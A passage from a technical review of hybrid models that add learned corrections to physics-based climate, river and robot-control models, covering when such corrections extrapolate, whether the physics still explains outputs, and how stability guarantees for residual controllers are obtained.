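| Correction with winds, learned detector | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

One correction crashed the model on its own, but it produced the most accurate simulation of all when the learned detector switched it off in about half of the columns. The correction without winds was already stable, and adding the detector made all three of its errors slightly larger.

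The range check prevented the crash, but the simulated climate was far worse than the base model's. The check tests each height separately, so it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a warm layer above a cold one when the two never occurred together in the training data.

When the detector acts also matters. Without a detector, the upper air in the tropics gradually became too warm, then suddenly much hotter just before the crash. A less sensitive version of the learned detector responded to the warming in time to prevent the crash but too late to prevent the bias. It then switched the correction off in nearly every column near the equator, and the air there stayed too warm. A more sensitive version acted early enough to prevent the warming.

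The test does not show how well the detector would work in a different climate, because the same one-year simulation supplied both the training data and the benchmark. Most of the unfamiliar columns probably arose because the correction had pushed the model away from the training data, whereas a warmer world would produce columns that are unfamiliar but real.

### Why fading to zero does not improve the base model

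When w is 0 in post-processing, the corrected system gives the base model's output, including any error, such as a forecast that is 3 °C too cold. Switching off the correction is a useful safeguard if engineers have validated the base model in the conditions where this happens and its error there is acceptable. If those conditions are also outside the base model's validated domain, switching it off replaces one untested output with another.

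Switching off the correction does not always restore the model the engineers validated. If they refitted the model's parameters while training the correction, they also need to put back the original values.

A detector also tests only whether an input resembles the data the correction was fitted to, not whether the correction is right. After an upgrade to a weather model, the old correction may be wrong even though the inputs look much the same. Conversely, a correction for a thermometer that always reads 1 °C too high may still be right in record heat.

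Reducing the correction gradually avoids a sudden jump at the edge of the conditions it was fitted to. Sanford and colleagues found that corrections were often largest there, so switching them off abruptly created sharp differences between neighbouring columns. Reducing them gradually smoothed out these differences but changed the errors only a little. In one version, the temperature error fell from 1.58 to 1.45 K, while the water vapour error rose from 2.66 to 2.69 kg/m².

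Fading can also break a guarantee that the model meets both with and without the full correction. The river model's forecast flow rises by at least 0.5 units for each unit of rain, and adding a constant correction of +3 doesn't change that. But if the correction fades steadily to zero as rain increases from 20 to 24 units, it falls by 0.75 for each unit of rain. The corrected flow can then fall by 0.25 per unit as the rain becomes extreme. Spreading the fade over more than 6 units of rain avoids this.

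### Hybrid river models on extreme floods

In a large test on floods, putting physical structure around a neural network made little difference to how well it extrapolated. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, compared three kinds of model on 531 river basins in the United States. The first was HBV, a simple hydrological model that represents a basin as a set of connected water stores. The second was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns from sequences of data and contains no hydrological equations. The third was a hybrid that used an LSTM to set the parameters of 16 copies of HBV and averaged their flows. The hybrid did not add a correction to the output, so the test is only indirect evidence about additive corrections.

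The researchers trained the models only on years without a large flood, meaning one expected in a basin about once in five years, and tested them on years that had one. A 365-day gap between the training and test periods stopped information from leaking from one period to the other.

The LSTM did best over the whole test period, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than always predicting the average flow. The LSTM was still slightly ahead for floods expected once in 5 to 25 years. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid had similar errors, and beyond the 100-year level HBV's were similar too. The hybrid had slightly lower errors in the most extreme cases and could produce higher peak flows, but its median errors differed from the LSTM's by less than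 the variation between training runs with different random starts.

These results suggest that a purely learned model need not extrapolate worse than a physical one, and they show that adding physical structure does not reliably help. One reason may be that HBV is a rough description of a river basin. It assumes, for example, that outflow is proportional to the amount of water stored, and that snow melts in proportion to how far the air temperature is above a threshold. These rules are less likely than conservation of water to hold in an extreme flood.

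The LSTM and the hybrid also learned from all the basins together, while the researchers fitted HBV to each basin separately. A flood that is extreme for one river may be ordinary for another, so pooling data from different places can turn some extrapolation into interpolation, provided that the places behave alike.

### Putting the correction inside the equations

The corrective source term approach adds the learned term to the base model's equation instead of its output. For the temperature T of a solid object, the corrected equation might be

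rate of change of T = diffusion of heat + known heat sources + σ

where σ is the network's output. The solver then calculates the temperatures as usual, so any heat that σ adds spreads through the object according to the diffusion equation, and the boundary conditions still apply. *Combining physics-based and data-driven techniques for reliable hybrid analysis and modeling* (2022) uses this approach for heat flow in two dimensions, where the base model lacks a heat source or has the wrong conductivity.

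The base model's equation is incomplete, so its two sides differ when the true temperatures are put into it. If σ equals that difference at every point and time, the true temperatures satisfy the corrected equation. This mathematical argument for the approach shows that a correct σ exists, just as some discrepancy δ exists for every parameter value, but it does not show that a network will find the correct σ in conditions it was not trained on.

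There is still a reason to expect better extrapolation. The network has to learn only the missing part, while the solver handles diffusion in new conditions as well as in old ones. *Combining physics-based and data-driven techniques for reliable hybrid analysis and modeling* therefore predicts that the hybrid will keep the physical model's ability to extrapolate. This should work best when the missing part is simple. For example, the σ that corrects for a missing heater with constant output is the same on hot and cold days, but the σ that corrects for a wrong conductivity changes with the temperature pattern.

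Experiments mostly support the prediction. *Deep neural network enabled corrective source term approach to hybrid analysis* (2021) reports tests on heat problems with invented exact solutions, including some problems outside the range of the training data. The physical model's errors were about as large outside that range as inside it, and they were large in both because the model omitted the heat source. A purely learned model usually did better, and the hybrid was generally the most accurate. In one case the purely learned model got the shape of the temperature curve wrong, while the hybrid got it right. In the hardest case, all three got it wrong.

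These were clean tests, with known solutions and a deliberately incomplete equation, so real measurements are likely to be harder. A wrong σ can do more harm than a wrong correction to a finished output, because unwanted heat can build up from step to step even if σ is clipped. If engineers know that the object has no missing heat source, they can use projection to keep σ from adding net energy at any step, and this limit also holds outside the training data.

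## Does the trusted model still explain the output?

People can use a physics-based model to explain its output. If a river model forecasts a flood, a hydrologist can look up how full the soil was in the model and how much rain ran off. A corrected system keeps this advantage only if its physical part still works as its equations describe. People often expect the advantage to remain because part of the system is still physics, but neither that nor an accurate forecast shows that the equations still describe how the physical part works.

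### An absurd model that forecasts well

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested this on 669 river basins in Great Britain. Their base model divides a basin into five stores of water: snow, soil, and three that feed the river at different speeds. Hydrologists normally fit one fixed value per basin for each of its eight parameters. In the hybrid, an LSTM (the type of network used in the flood tests above) set new values for each day based on the weather and fixed features of the basin. The model's equations then calculated the flow. The researchers trained the network on data from 1980–1997 and tested it on data from 1998–2008.

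They scored the forecasts by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, as in the flood tests:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − forecast flow)² / Σ(observed flow − average flow)²

A score of 0.84 means the squared errors add up to 16% of what they would be if the forecast were always the average flow.

The researchers then repeated the test with two other base models. One was a single store with two parameters. The other was deliberately absurd, with rain entering the deep groundwater first, rising through a shallower store to the soil, and flowing from there into the river. The table shows medians across the basins, and its last column compares each hybrid's simulated soil moisture with separate estimates.

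| Base model | NSE alone | NSE with the network | Soil moisture correlation with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Absurd model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (network only) | – | 0.87 | – |

With the network, the absurd model beat the sound model used alone in 60% of basins. It also scored higher in 60 basins with little human influence, 0.82 against 0.76, so dams and water withdrawals, which the sound model does not represent, do not explain its advantage. Because the network can compensate for wrong physics, a hybrid's accuracy is poor evidence that its physics is right.

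The equations did preserve one physical property, because they conserve water whatever parameters the network sets. This constraint also reduced accuracy in some basins. The sound hybrid scored below zero in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the network alone. In 37 of the 44, the sound model alone had also done very badly, which suggests faulty weather data. A network on its own can compensate for rainfall readings that are too low, but a model that conserves water cannot add the missing rain. A corrected system can therefore keep a guarantee built into its equations even when those equations no longer explain its output as they seem to.

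### Why the usual reassurance fails

Modellers often defend a hybrid by checking an internal quantity that the network never saw in training. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared simulated soil moisture with ERA5-Land, a dataset that estimates past land conditions by combining a model with observations. The comparison barely distinguished the sound hybrid, with a correlation of 0.86, from the absurd hybrid, with 0.85. The sound model without a network also reached 0.86.

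The test is too easy to show that the physics is right, because even an absurd model passes it. Rain fills the soil store and dry weather empties it in every version, so almost any store driven by the right weather will follow the data.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also found evidence that a well-built physical part can keep its meaning. Soil moisture in the sound hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with soil moisture in the sound model alone, though some of this agreement must come from the shared weather. In one basin, the network varied the soil parameters with the seasons in a physically plausible way, so that less water left the soil in dry periods and more in wet ones. In another, most parameters fluctuated rapidly while the score rose from 0.73 to 0.90. The researchers attribute these fluctuations to the network compensating for processes that the model lacks. They conclude that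 the network "partially" compromises the model's interpretability.

### How a network bypasses the physics

In a February 2026 follow-up, *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues try to measure this compensation. They reason that a network attached to a perfect model would have nothing to adjust, so its parameters would stay constant. The more the network has to compensate, the more its internal activity should vary.

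They measure the variation by entropy:

H = −∫ p(h) log p(h) dh

Here h stands for the network's hidden states, 64 numbers that it updates every day and uses to calculate the parameters, and p is their probability density over the test period. Less variation means lower entropy. For a single number spread evenly over a range of width w, the entropy is log w, which is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01. The benchmark is a network of the same size with no physical model attached. If the hybrid's entropy is lower than the benchmark's, the physics has made the task easier, and if it is higher, the network is working around the physics.

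The first measure, the entropy of the parameters themselves, gave misleading rankings. Adding a useless parameter that hardly varies lowers the total, so a model can look better just because it has more parameters. Hidden states avoid this problem because every network has the same number of them.

In a controlled test, the researchers generated artificial river flow from a simple model with three constant parameters. They then tested two hybrids. In the first, which contained the same model, the network found the true parameter values and barely changed them. The second had a wrong formula for the outflow, and its network kept changing the parameters as the flow rose and fell. Both hybrids forecast the flow almost perfectly, but the second had higher entropy.

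The parameters also show how a network can bypass a store of water. In the British models, the amount leaving the soil is

outflow = inflow × (content / capacity)^β

Suppose the soil holds 80 mm of water, its capacity is 400 mm and β is 1. If 10 mm of rain arrives, 2 mm flows out and the soil keeps the rest. If the network lowers the capacity to 80 mm that day, all 10 mm flows out and the soil stores none of it, even though the equation still holds and water is still conserved.

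Álvarez Chaves and colleagues found this pattern with the absurd model in one basin. The network kept the soil's capacity close to its current content and held the groundwater store almost constant. The three stores together behaved like one store with a delay. In the same basin, the sound hybrid did not use its slow groundwater store and sent most of the water through the fast one. Its river flow looked much like the sound model's, so comparing the two flows would not have revealed the change.

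Across 671 basins, the network without physics had the lowest entropy in 91% of cases, so the physical models usually made the task harder. The sound hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 basins. The absurd hybrid had a lower median entropy than the sound one, apparently because a simple chain of stores is easy to turn into something useful. Low entropy can therefore mean either that the network has kept the physics intact or that it has easily rewritten it.

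Referees pressed this point during the open review. In *Reply to RC2 'Comment on egusphere-2025-1699'*, lead author Alvarez Chaves presents entropy as a diagnostic tool, not a way to choose between models. In a later report published by EGUsphere, a referee still declined to support publication, arguing that low entropy does not show correct physics and that engineers should not let a network vary every parameter. The published paper includes a version of the sound model in which only one parameter varies. This restriction removed most of the network's freedom to rewrite the model, but also most of the benefit. The restricted version was only slightly more accurate than the fixed model, and its entropy was higher than when all eight parameters varied.

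The plots of stores and parameters are better evidence of a bypass than the entropy score, because they show which store stopped working and how. The score is useful for deciding which basins to examine.

### What an additive correction leaves visible

When a correction g(x) is added to the base model's finished output f(x), engineers can record both for every case and see how large the correction is, and in which seasons or kinds of weather it grows. With a 1 °C clip, the physical explanation accounts for all but at most 1 °C of the forecast. A network that alters the model's parameters, or an in-loop correction, leaves no record of the uncorrected forecast.

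If the correction is not clipped, the base model's output may be visible but have no effect on the result. Suppose the base model forecasts 20 °C and a network computes its own forecast of 19.2 °C from other data. If the network subtracts the base forecast from its own and outputs the difference, −0.8 °C, adding that to the base forecast gives 19.2 °C, and would do so for any base forecast. The log would show the same −0.8 °C if the network had instead corrected an error in the base model.

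Engineers can tell the two apart by raising the base output by 1 °C, holding the network's other inputs fixed, and measuring how much the final output changes. In the earlier EMOS example, the corrected mean was 0.5 + 0.95m, so it would rise by 0.95 °C. If the network had replaced the base model, the final output would not change. The result is only approximate when the other inputs also come from the base model, because raising the base output alone creates an unrealistic combination of inputs.

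Álvarez Chaves and colleagues also tested a kind of post-processing in which a network received the flow and internal states of a fixed river model and produced a new forecast. With each of the three river models, accuracy was close to that of the network alone. The absurd model's output lowered the network's entropy in nearly 80% of basins, so a physical model's output can be useful to a network even when the physics makes no sense.

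### When engineers train both parts together

When engineers fit the base model and the network together, the confounding between parameters and discrepancy described earlier can make the physical explanation arbitrary. Suppose the truth is y = 3x, the base model is ax and the correction is bx. Any values with a + b = 3 give identical forecasts everywhere, including a = −5 with b = 8, where the base model has the wrong sign. Freezing the base model before training the network avoids this ambiguity.

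The ambiguity can be large. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026) describes a global model of water and carbon in which networks set the physical parameters. Observations constrain the total water that evaporates from land, but not the share that passes through plants. Ten versions that differed only in their random starts agreed on this share to within about 3 percentage points. The researchers then trained ten versions with an added term that pushed their answers apart and was designed not to interfere with the fit to observations. The shares in these versions spread over 49 points, yet every version fitted the test data better than the worst of the original ten. Agreement between retrained copies is therefore weak evidence that the data determine an internal quantity.

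### Penalising the size of the correction

One remedy is to choose, among all the splits that fit the data, the one with the smallest correction. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, call their version APHYNITY. It solves

minimise ‖g‖ subject to f + g matching the observed behaviour

where ‖g‖ is the overall size of the correction across the data. For y = 3x, this gives a = 3 and b = 0. They prove that the split is unique if every possible behaviour has exactly one closest match among the physical models allowed.

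In simulated tests, the method recovered parameters much more accurately than fitting the incomplete physics alone. For a swinging pendulum whose base model ignored friction, the error in the estimated parameter fell from 13.2% to 4.0%. For two chemicals that react and spread, it fell from 67.6% to 2.3%, compared with 6.4% under ordinary joint training. The size of the correction also indicated how much physics was missing, since for the pendulum it was 132 when the base model left out friction and 8.5 when it included friction.

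A unique split between the base model and the correction can still be wrong. In the simple machine from the previous section, the best-fitting straight line leaves the correction with the smallest average square. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the penalty therefore gives the same wrong efficiency as before, 0.565 instead of 0.65, because it assigns to the base model everything the base model can reproduce, including part of the friction.

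The pendulum is an easier case because its friction is strongest at the bottom of the swing, where gravity has no pull along the path. Changing the gravity term cannot reproduce the friction there. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, tested the penalty on a harder case, a spring whose force is not proportional to its stretch, using a base model in which it is. The estimated stiffness had an error of 0.187, probably because the missing force rises with the stretch, so a wrong stiffness can account for part of it. Takeishi's own method, which favours solutions that still fit when the network's weights change slightly, had an error of 0.013, but it does not guarantee the correct value either.

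A strong penalty can also make predictions less accurate. In Takeishi's pendulum test, it cut the parameter error from 0.020 to 0.0004 but raised the prediction error from 0.09 to 0.43. Engineers can then hold the parameter at its estimated value and retrain the network without the penalty.

The penalty can also let the network relearn physics that the formula could express in full. This can happen when an algorithm chooses the physical terms from a list and shrinks their coefficients to keep the formula short. *OrthoReg* (Richter and Kilbertus, 2026) gives an example in which the truth is the sum of two terms that are both on the list. With typical penalties of 1 on the correction and 0.5 on the coefficients, the best solution gives each physical term a weight of 0.5, and the network supplies another 0.25 of each. Richter and Kilbertus propose penalising the overlap between the correction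 and the listed terms. This would not help with the simple machine, where the real friction overlaps with the straight line.

Modellers can also avoid the problem by improving the physics. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) used AI agents to help refine a river model under fixed physical rules, such as conservation of water. The refined model's median efficiency was 0.863 on 602 British basins, compared with 0.869 for an LSTM. On 505 Australian basins that played no part in its development, it scored 0.778 and the LSTM 0.762. The model has 35 parameters per basin, which stay fixed over time, so they cannot follow each day's flow as the network's parameters did. With 35 parameters, though, more than one set of values could still explain the same river's flow.

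### Checks for a bypassed base model

A reviewer can copy the British experiment by having the team replace the base model with a deliberately wrong one, retrain the correction, and repeat every test it offered as evidence for the physics. For a temperature forecast, the wrong base could be the forecast for the same date in another year. If the wrong version passes a test about as well as the right one, that test does not support the physics. The team should also train a network with no base model to measure how much accuracy the physics adds.

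Swapping in the wrong model without retraining tests whether the deployed correction relies on the base model. If the output hardly changes, the correction does not rely on it. If the output gets much worse, the correction does, but possibly in a way the designers did not intend.

When a network sets parameters, the reviewer should plot them over time with the model's internal states. Warning signs include a store whose level never changes, a store whose capacity rises and falls with its content, and parameters stuck at the edge of their permitted range. The absurd model's parameters reached their lower limits because training pushed the model toward removing the delays in its first two stores.

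When engineers trained the parts together, the reviewer can ask for versions deliberately made to differ, using the method that Gikalo and colleagues describe. If equally accurate versions give different values for an internal quantity, the team needs to measure that quantity before anyone relies on it. Matching values are less conclusive, because the method can miss other possible answers.

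## Does a corrected controller stay stable?

Adding a learned command to a stable controller can make it unstable, even if the command always pushes in the right direction. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the command's size, how strongly it reacts to errors, or what information the network receives. Each method relies on different knowledge about the base controller and its surroundings.

A controller works in a closed loop. It measures the state, sends a command, then measures the state that the command helped to produce. The loop is stable if small disturbances cause only small deviations from the target, and the deviations die out once the disturbances stop. For example, a stable cruise control returns to 100 km/h after a hill, while an unstable one might overshoot to 105, drop to 90 and then climb to 120.

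Suppose x is a robot's distance from its target, and the base controller removes a tenth of that distance at each step. If r is the learned command, the distance after one step is

x′ = 0.9x + r

Without r, the robot approaches the target. If the network outputs r = 0.2x, the distance becomes 1.1x and grows at every step. If it outputs r = −2x, the correction pushes the robot towards the target, as the base controller does, but the distance becomes −1.1x, so the robot overshoots by more each time.

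### Residual reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In residual reinforcement learning, the network's output is added to an existing controller's command. Silver and colleagues, whose block-pushing task appeared earlier, and Johannink, Bahl and colleagues introduced the method independently in 2018. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, by Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, uses a hand-designed controller that responds only to the robot's own state, while the network also responds to the objects around the robot.

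The robot had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 trials, with or without the learned command. When they were misaligned, it succeeded in 2 of 20 trials alone and 15 of 20 with the learned command. Training the learned command took about three hours on the real robot.

Johannink and colleagues note that a well-designed base controller can make the robot's position errors decay exponentially, but only if one ignores the learned command. Even then, the guarantee covers only the robot's arm, and the blocks can still fall over.

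Some later methods also let the network change the base controller's parameters. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) warns that this weakens any safety guarantee the base controller has. It also describes an attempt to preserve the guarantee by allowing only linear corrections, which limits how much the controller can improve. But linearity alone does not ensure stability, since 0.2x and −2x are both linear.

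### Limiting the size of the learned command

Clipping a learned command gives it bounded authority, a fixed limit on how far it can move the base command. Suppose a clip keeps r between −0.1 and 0.1. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.1

If the robot starts at a distance of 5 from the target, its distance after n steps is at most 1 + 4 × 0.9ⁿ, whatever the network outputs. This bound is about 1.5 after 20 steps and 1.02 after 50, and it approaches 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 as n grows.

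The correction weakens the guarantee, though, from reaching the target to staying near it. If the network outputs 0.1 at every step, the robot settles at a distance of 1, whereas the base controller alone would bring it to 0.

In a nonlinear system, this guarantee also requires the base controller to work throughout the region around the target. Suppose the robot's motor is too weak to bring it back from distances beyond 2. With a limit of 0.1 on the learned command, a robot that starts near the target stays within a distance of 1. With a limit of 0.3, the network could push it towards a distance of 3, and the motor couldn't bring it back once it passed 2. The limit here has to stay below 0.2.

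*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit of this kind for a six-joint robot arm. The base system combines a predictive controller with a disturbance observer, which estimates unexpected forces from the arm's motion and cancels them. The observer filters out changes faster than about 1.8 Hz and misses some friction, so the network learns to supply the missing torque.

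Their analysis uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and shows that a system is settling if it keeps falling. They use the predictive controller's own cost, V, and show that

V(next step) − V(now) ≤ −c‖x‖² + γ‖d‖

where x is the tracking error and d is the disturbance that remains after cancellation. The constant c measures how strongly the controller reduces errors, and γ how strongly disturbances increase the cost. The two terms balance at an error of size ρ when the disturbance is cρ²/γ, so this is the most disturbance the controller can absorb at that error. Halving the permitted error cuts this allowance to a quarter. A wrong learned torque uses up part of the allowance, so code limits the torque according to the arm's current state.

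After training only in simulation, the network reduced tracking error on a real arm by 27.8%. When the arm's base vibrated, a disturbance absent from training, the reduction was 38.0%.

The proof holds only if there is a region in which the base controller has the required properties. Kim and colleagues assume that this region exists, because calculating one for a six-joint arm is intractable. They also estimate c from data. The code enforces the limit exactly, but the right value for the limit depends on this assumption and estimate.

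### Limited corrections without a stability proof

Limiting a correction does not guarantee stability if nobody knows how much disturbance the base loop can tolerate. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (Iscan and Temiz, 2026) provides an example with a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. Its learned supervisor changes the targets given to a conventional autopilot and does not move the control surfaces itself. At each decision, it can change the airspeed target by 2 m/s, the altitude target by 10 m or the heading target by 3°, or change nothing. Code then keeps the targets within fixed ranges.

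Two versions of the controller were tested in 20 windy scenarios lasting 45 to 60 seconds. The plain version chooses from a learned table of values. The filtered version also estimates future costs and removes changes that look risky.

| Error | Autopilot alone | Plain supervisor | Filtered supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from path (m) | 338.6 | 88.8 | 44.8 |
| Median distance from path (m) | 170.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
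| Mean airspeed error (m/s) | 10.5 | 15.1 | 15.2 |

Two scenarios accounted for almost all of the difference between the two supervisors. In these, the plain version's path errors were 493 m and 620 m, compared with 57 m and 215 m for the filtered version. Iscan and Temiz describe the plain version as diverging in these scenarios, although every change it made was within the limits.

The large path errors of the autopilot alone probably exaggerate the benefit of learning, because the autopilot holds a heading rather than a course over the ground, so a crosswind can carry the aircraft off its path. In a separate test with eight-second flights, the autopilot alone stayed closest to the path. The supervisors also kept learning during the test flights, so the results do not show how a policy that had stopped learning would perform.

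Both learned versions also included a hand-written helper that adjusts the throttle, pitch and elevator. The autopilot alone did not have it, so the test does not isolate the effect of learning. The helper can switch on in strong wind even when the supervisor changes nothing, so even if engineers had proved the original autopilot stable, they would need a new proof for the autopilot with the helper. Iscan and Temiz state that their system has no formal stability or safety certificate.

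In other recent work, the base controller is a neural network with no stability proof. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, freeze such a controller and add a correction that adapts while a simulated robot operates. Under moderate faults, the correction improved the reward by up to 66% for a two-legged runner and 53% for a humanoid. The improvements were smaller under severe faults.

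Fixed caps limit the size of this correction, and it fades when performance is good. Another rule blocks corrections that oppose the base policy. That rule alone would not ensure stability, since the command −2x in the earlier example always pushed the same way as the base controller. Jayasinghe and colleagues do not attempt a general convergence proof, which they consider intractable for such complex robots under unknown faults. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a gate that controls how much of a bounded correction reaches the robot.

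*Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction only where the base policy is uncertain. This restriction is meant to speed up training, not to serve as a safeguard. The uncertainty threshold shrinks towards zero as training continues, so the correction eventually acts everywhere. The evidence for the method is success rates on robot tasks, such as lifting a block or moving a can, and these do not establish stability.

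### The small-gain test

A limit on how strongly the correction reacts can guarantee that the robot returns to its target. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, measured over the whole run. Suppose the base loop has a gain of 4, so that a disturbance of total size w causes deviations of total size at most 4w. If the correction has a gain of 0.2, its total size is at most 0.2 times that of the deviations. The base loop then receives both the disturbance and the correction, so

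‖x‖ ≤ 4(‖w‖ + 0.2‖x‖) = 4‖w‖ + 0.8‖x‖

Moving 0.8‖x‖ to the left and dividing by 0.2 gives ‖x‖ ≤ 20‖w‖. The deviations are bounded, so the loop is stable. This argument works whenever the product of the two gains is below 1, and here it is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the second gain were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the product would be 1.2 and the test would be inconclusive.

A corrected controller can pass the test and still perform worse than before. Here, the guaranteed upper bound on amplification has risen from 4 to 20. If the specification allows at most 10, the corrected loop is provably stable but may not meet the specification.

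The test can also reject useful corrections because it doesn't account for their direction. In the robot example, a steady push of 1 at every step moves the robot to a distance of 10, so the base loop's gain is 10 and the correction's gain must be below 0.1. The test rightly rejects r = 0.2x, but it also rejects r = −0.5x, which gives x′ = 0.4x and brings the robot to its target much faster.

Clipping does not limit gain in this sense. A correction of 0.1 is within the earlier limit, but it is ten times the error when the robot is 0.01 from its target. A gain limit forces the correction to shrink as the error shrinks, so the robot can settle at the target. Engineers can enforce such a limit by limiting the norms of the network's layers, as they do for monotonic models, if the network outputs zero when the error is zero. They also need a proven gain for the base loop, which is often hard to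 get for a nonlinear system.

### Checking the effect of each command

A less restrictive condition applies to the state that each command produces. *Physical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2023) adds a learned command to a linear controller. It defines a safe region as the states where V ≤ 1, with V a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables. The linear controller is designed so that, according to a linear model, each step reduces V to at most α times its previous value, where α is less than 1.

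Part of the reward for the learned policy is

R = V predicted with the base controller alone − V actually reached

If R is at least α − 1 at every step, the state stays in the safe region, because

V(next) ≤ αV + (1 − α) ≤ 1

Suppose α is 0.8 and V is now 0.5. The base controller alone would reduce V to 0.4 or less. The learned command and any model errors may together add 0.2, so V can rise to 0.6 without leaving the region. A stricter condition, R > (α − 1)V, also gives stability because it makes V fall at every step.

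The guarantee holds only if the policy meets the condition at every step. Training encourages this by rewarding high values of R, but does not ensure it. Cao and colleagues suggest monitoring the condition to decide when to stop training, but this covers only the states visited in training. They report that, on an inverted pendulum and a four-legged robot, their policy trained faster and was more robust than a purely data-driven one.

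Code can also enforce a similar condition by replacing any command that would violate it. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) report that a safety check in their earlier residual method intervened about 70% of the time on arms with many joints. At that rate, the robot usually carries out a replacement instead of the learned command. The check also relied on a learned Lyapunov function, so a proof would have to cover that function too.

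A new method learns the base controller's gains instead of a torque. On a two-joint arm, it reduced tracking error by 12 and 19 percentage points compared with a larger network when the effects of past motion on friction faded fairly quickly. When those effects lasted longer, four of ten training runs diverged or produced a policy that ignored the load.

### Stability by construction

In an ordinary residual policy, the learned command changes the state, and the changed state affects the next learned command. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, remove this feedback. Their network does not receive the state itself. It receives only the gap between the measured state and the state that a model of the base loop predicted. In simplified form, the learned command is

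ŵₜ = xₜ − f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁)

uₜ = M(ŵₜ, ŵₜ₋₁, …)

Here f is the model (including the base controller), u is the learned command, and M is a network whose output can depend on earlier gaps.

Suppose the robot was 2 units from its target and the learned command was 0.3. The model predicts a new distance of 0.9 × 2 + 0.3 = 2.1. If the measured distance is 2.4, the gap is 0.3, perhaps because something bumped the robot. Had the learned command been 1.3, the prediction and the measurement would both have been 1 higher, so the gap would still have been 0.3.

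Theorem 1 in the paper assumes that the model is exact and that the base loop is already stable, meaning that disturbances and added commands of finite total size always cause deviations of finite total size. If M is also stable in this sense, the corrected loop is stable. The proof has three steps:

1. The real system follows xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁) + wₜ, where w is the disturbance. Subtracting the model's prediction leaves ŵₜ = wₜ, so the network receives exactly the disturbance.
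2. The network's past commands do not affect the disturbance. If the disturbance has a finite total size, so does u = M(w), because M is stable.
3. The base loop therefore receives a disturbance and a learned command of finite total size. Since it is stable, the deviations also have a finite total size.

The theorem does not limit how strongly the network reacts, so a corrected controller can be stable and still perform terribly. Suppose M multiplies each gap by 50, and a single bump moves the robot 1 away from its target. The network outputs 50, and the robot jumps to a distance of 50.9. With no further bumps, the network then outputs 0, and the base controller brings the robot back within 1 of the target after 38 more steps. If the network multiplied the state by 50 instead, the distance would grow by a factor of 50.9 at every step.

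The theorem also has a converse: every controller that keeps the loop stable can be written in this form. For any such controller, let M be the rule that links each sequence of disturbances to the commands the controller would send. The new system then sends the same commands, so starting from the same state it also passes through the same states. For example, the learned command u = −0.4x gives x′ = 0.5x, and the matching M is

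uₜ = −0.4(wₜ + 0.5wₜ₋₁ + 0.25wₜ₋₂ + …)

In principle, then, the design allows every stable controller, including the many that the small-gain test excludes. In practice, engineers can search only the rules that their chosen type of network can represent. Furieri and colleagues use recurrent equilibrium networks, for which a fixed formula turns any set of training parameters into a stable network. They do not know whether these networks can approximate every stable rule.

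Because of that formula, the stability guarantee holds throughout training. Furieri and colleagues tested this on two simulated vehicles that had to reach their targets without hitting each other or two obstacles. The base controllers reached the targets but allowed collisions. After training on 100 starting positions, the corrected controllers avoided collisions in the tests shown. When they stopped training 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, the vehicles took worse routes, but the system remained stable.

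Later work relaxes some of the requirements. *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) extends the approach to systems in which sensors measure only part of the state. *Boosting the transient performance of reference tracking controllers with neural networks* (2025) applies it to controllers that follow a changing target. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) covers networks whose parts can join or leave. In a case study of a small direct-current power grid, the learned layer improved the voltage's response to changes in load and layout while keeping the modelled system stable.

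### How model error limits the network

No model of a real robot is exact, so the gap also contains the model's error. This error depends on the state, and therefore on earlier learned commands, which brings back the feedback that the design removed.

Suppose the model multiplies the distance by 0.9 at each step, but the real robot multiplies it by 0.95. The gap then contains 0.05 times the previous distance as well as the disturbance. A network that multiplies the gap by 50 adds 2.5 times that same distance to the next state, and the distance soon more than doubles at every step.

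Theorem 3 in the same paper shows how small the network's gain must be to rule this out:

gain of M < 1 / [gain of Δ × (gain of the real base loop + 1)]

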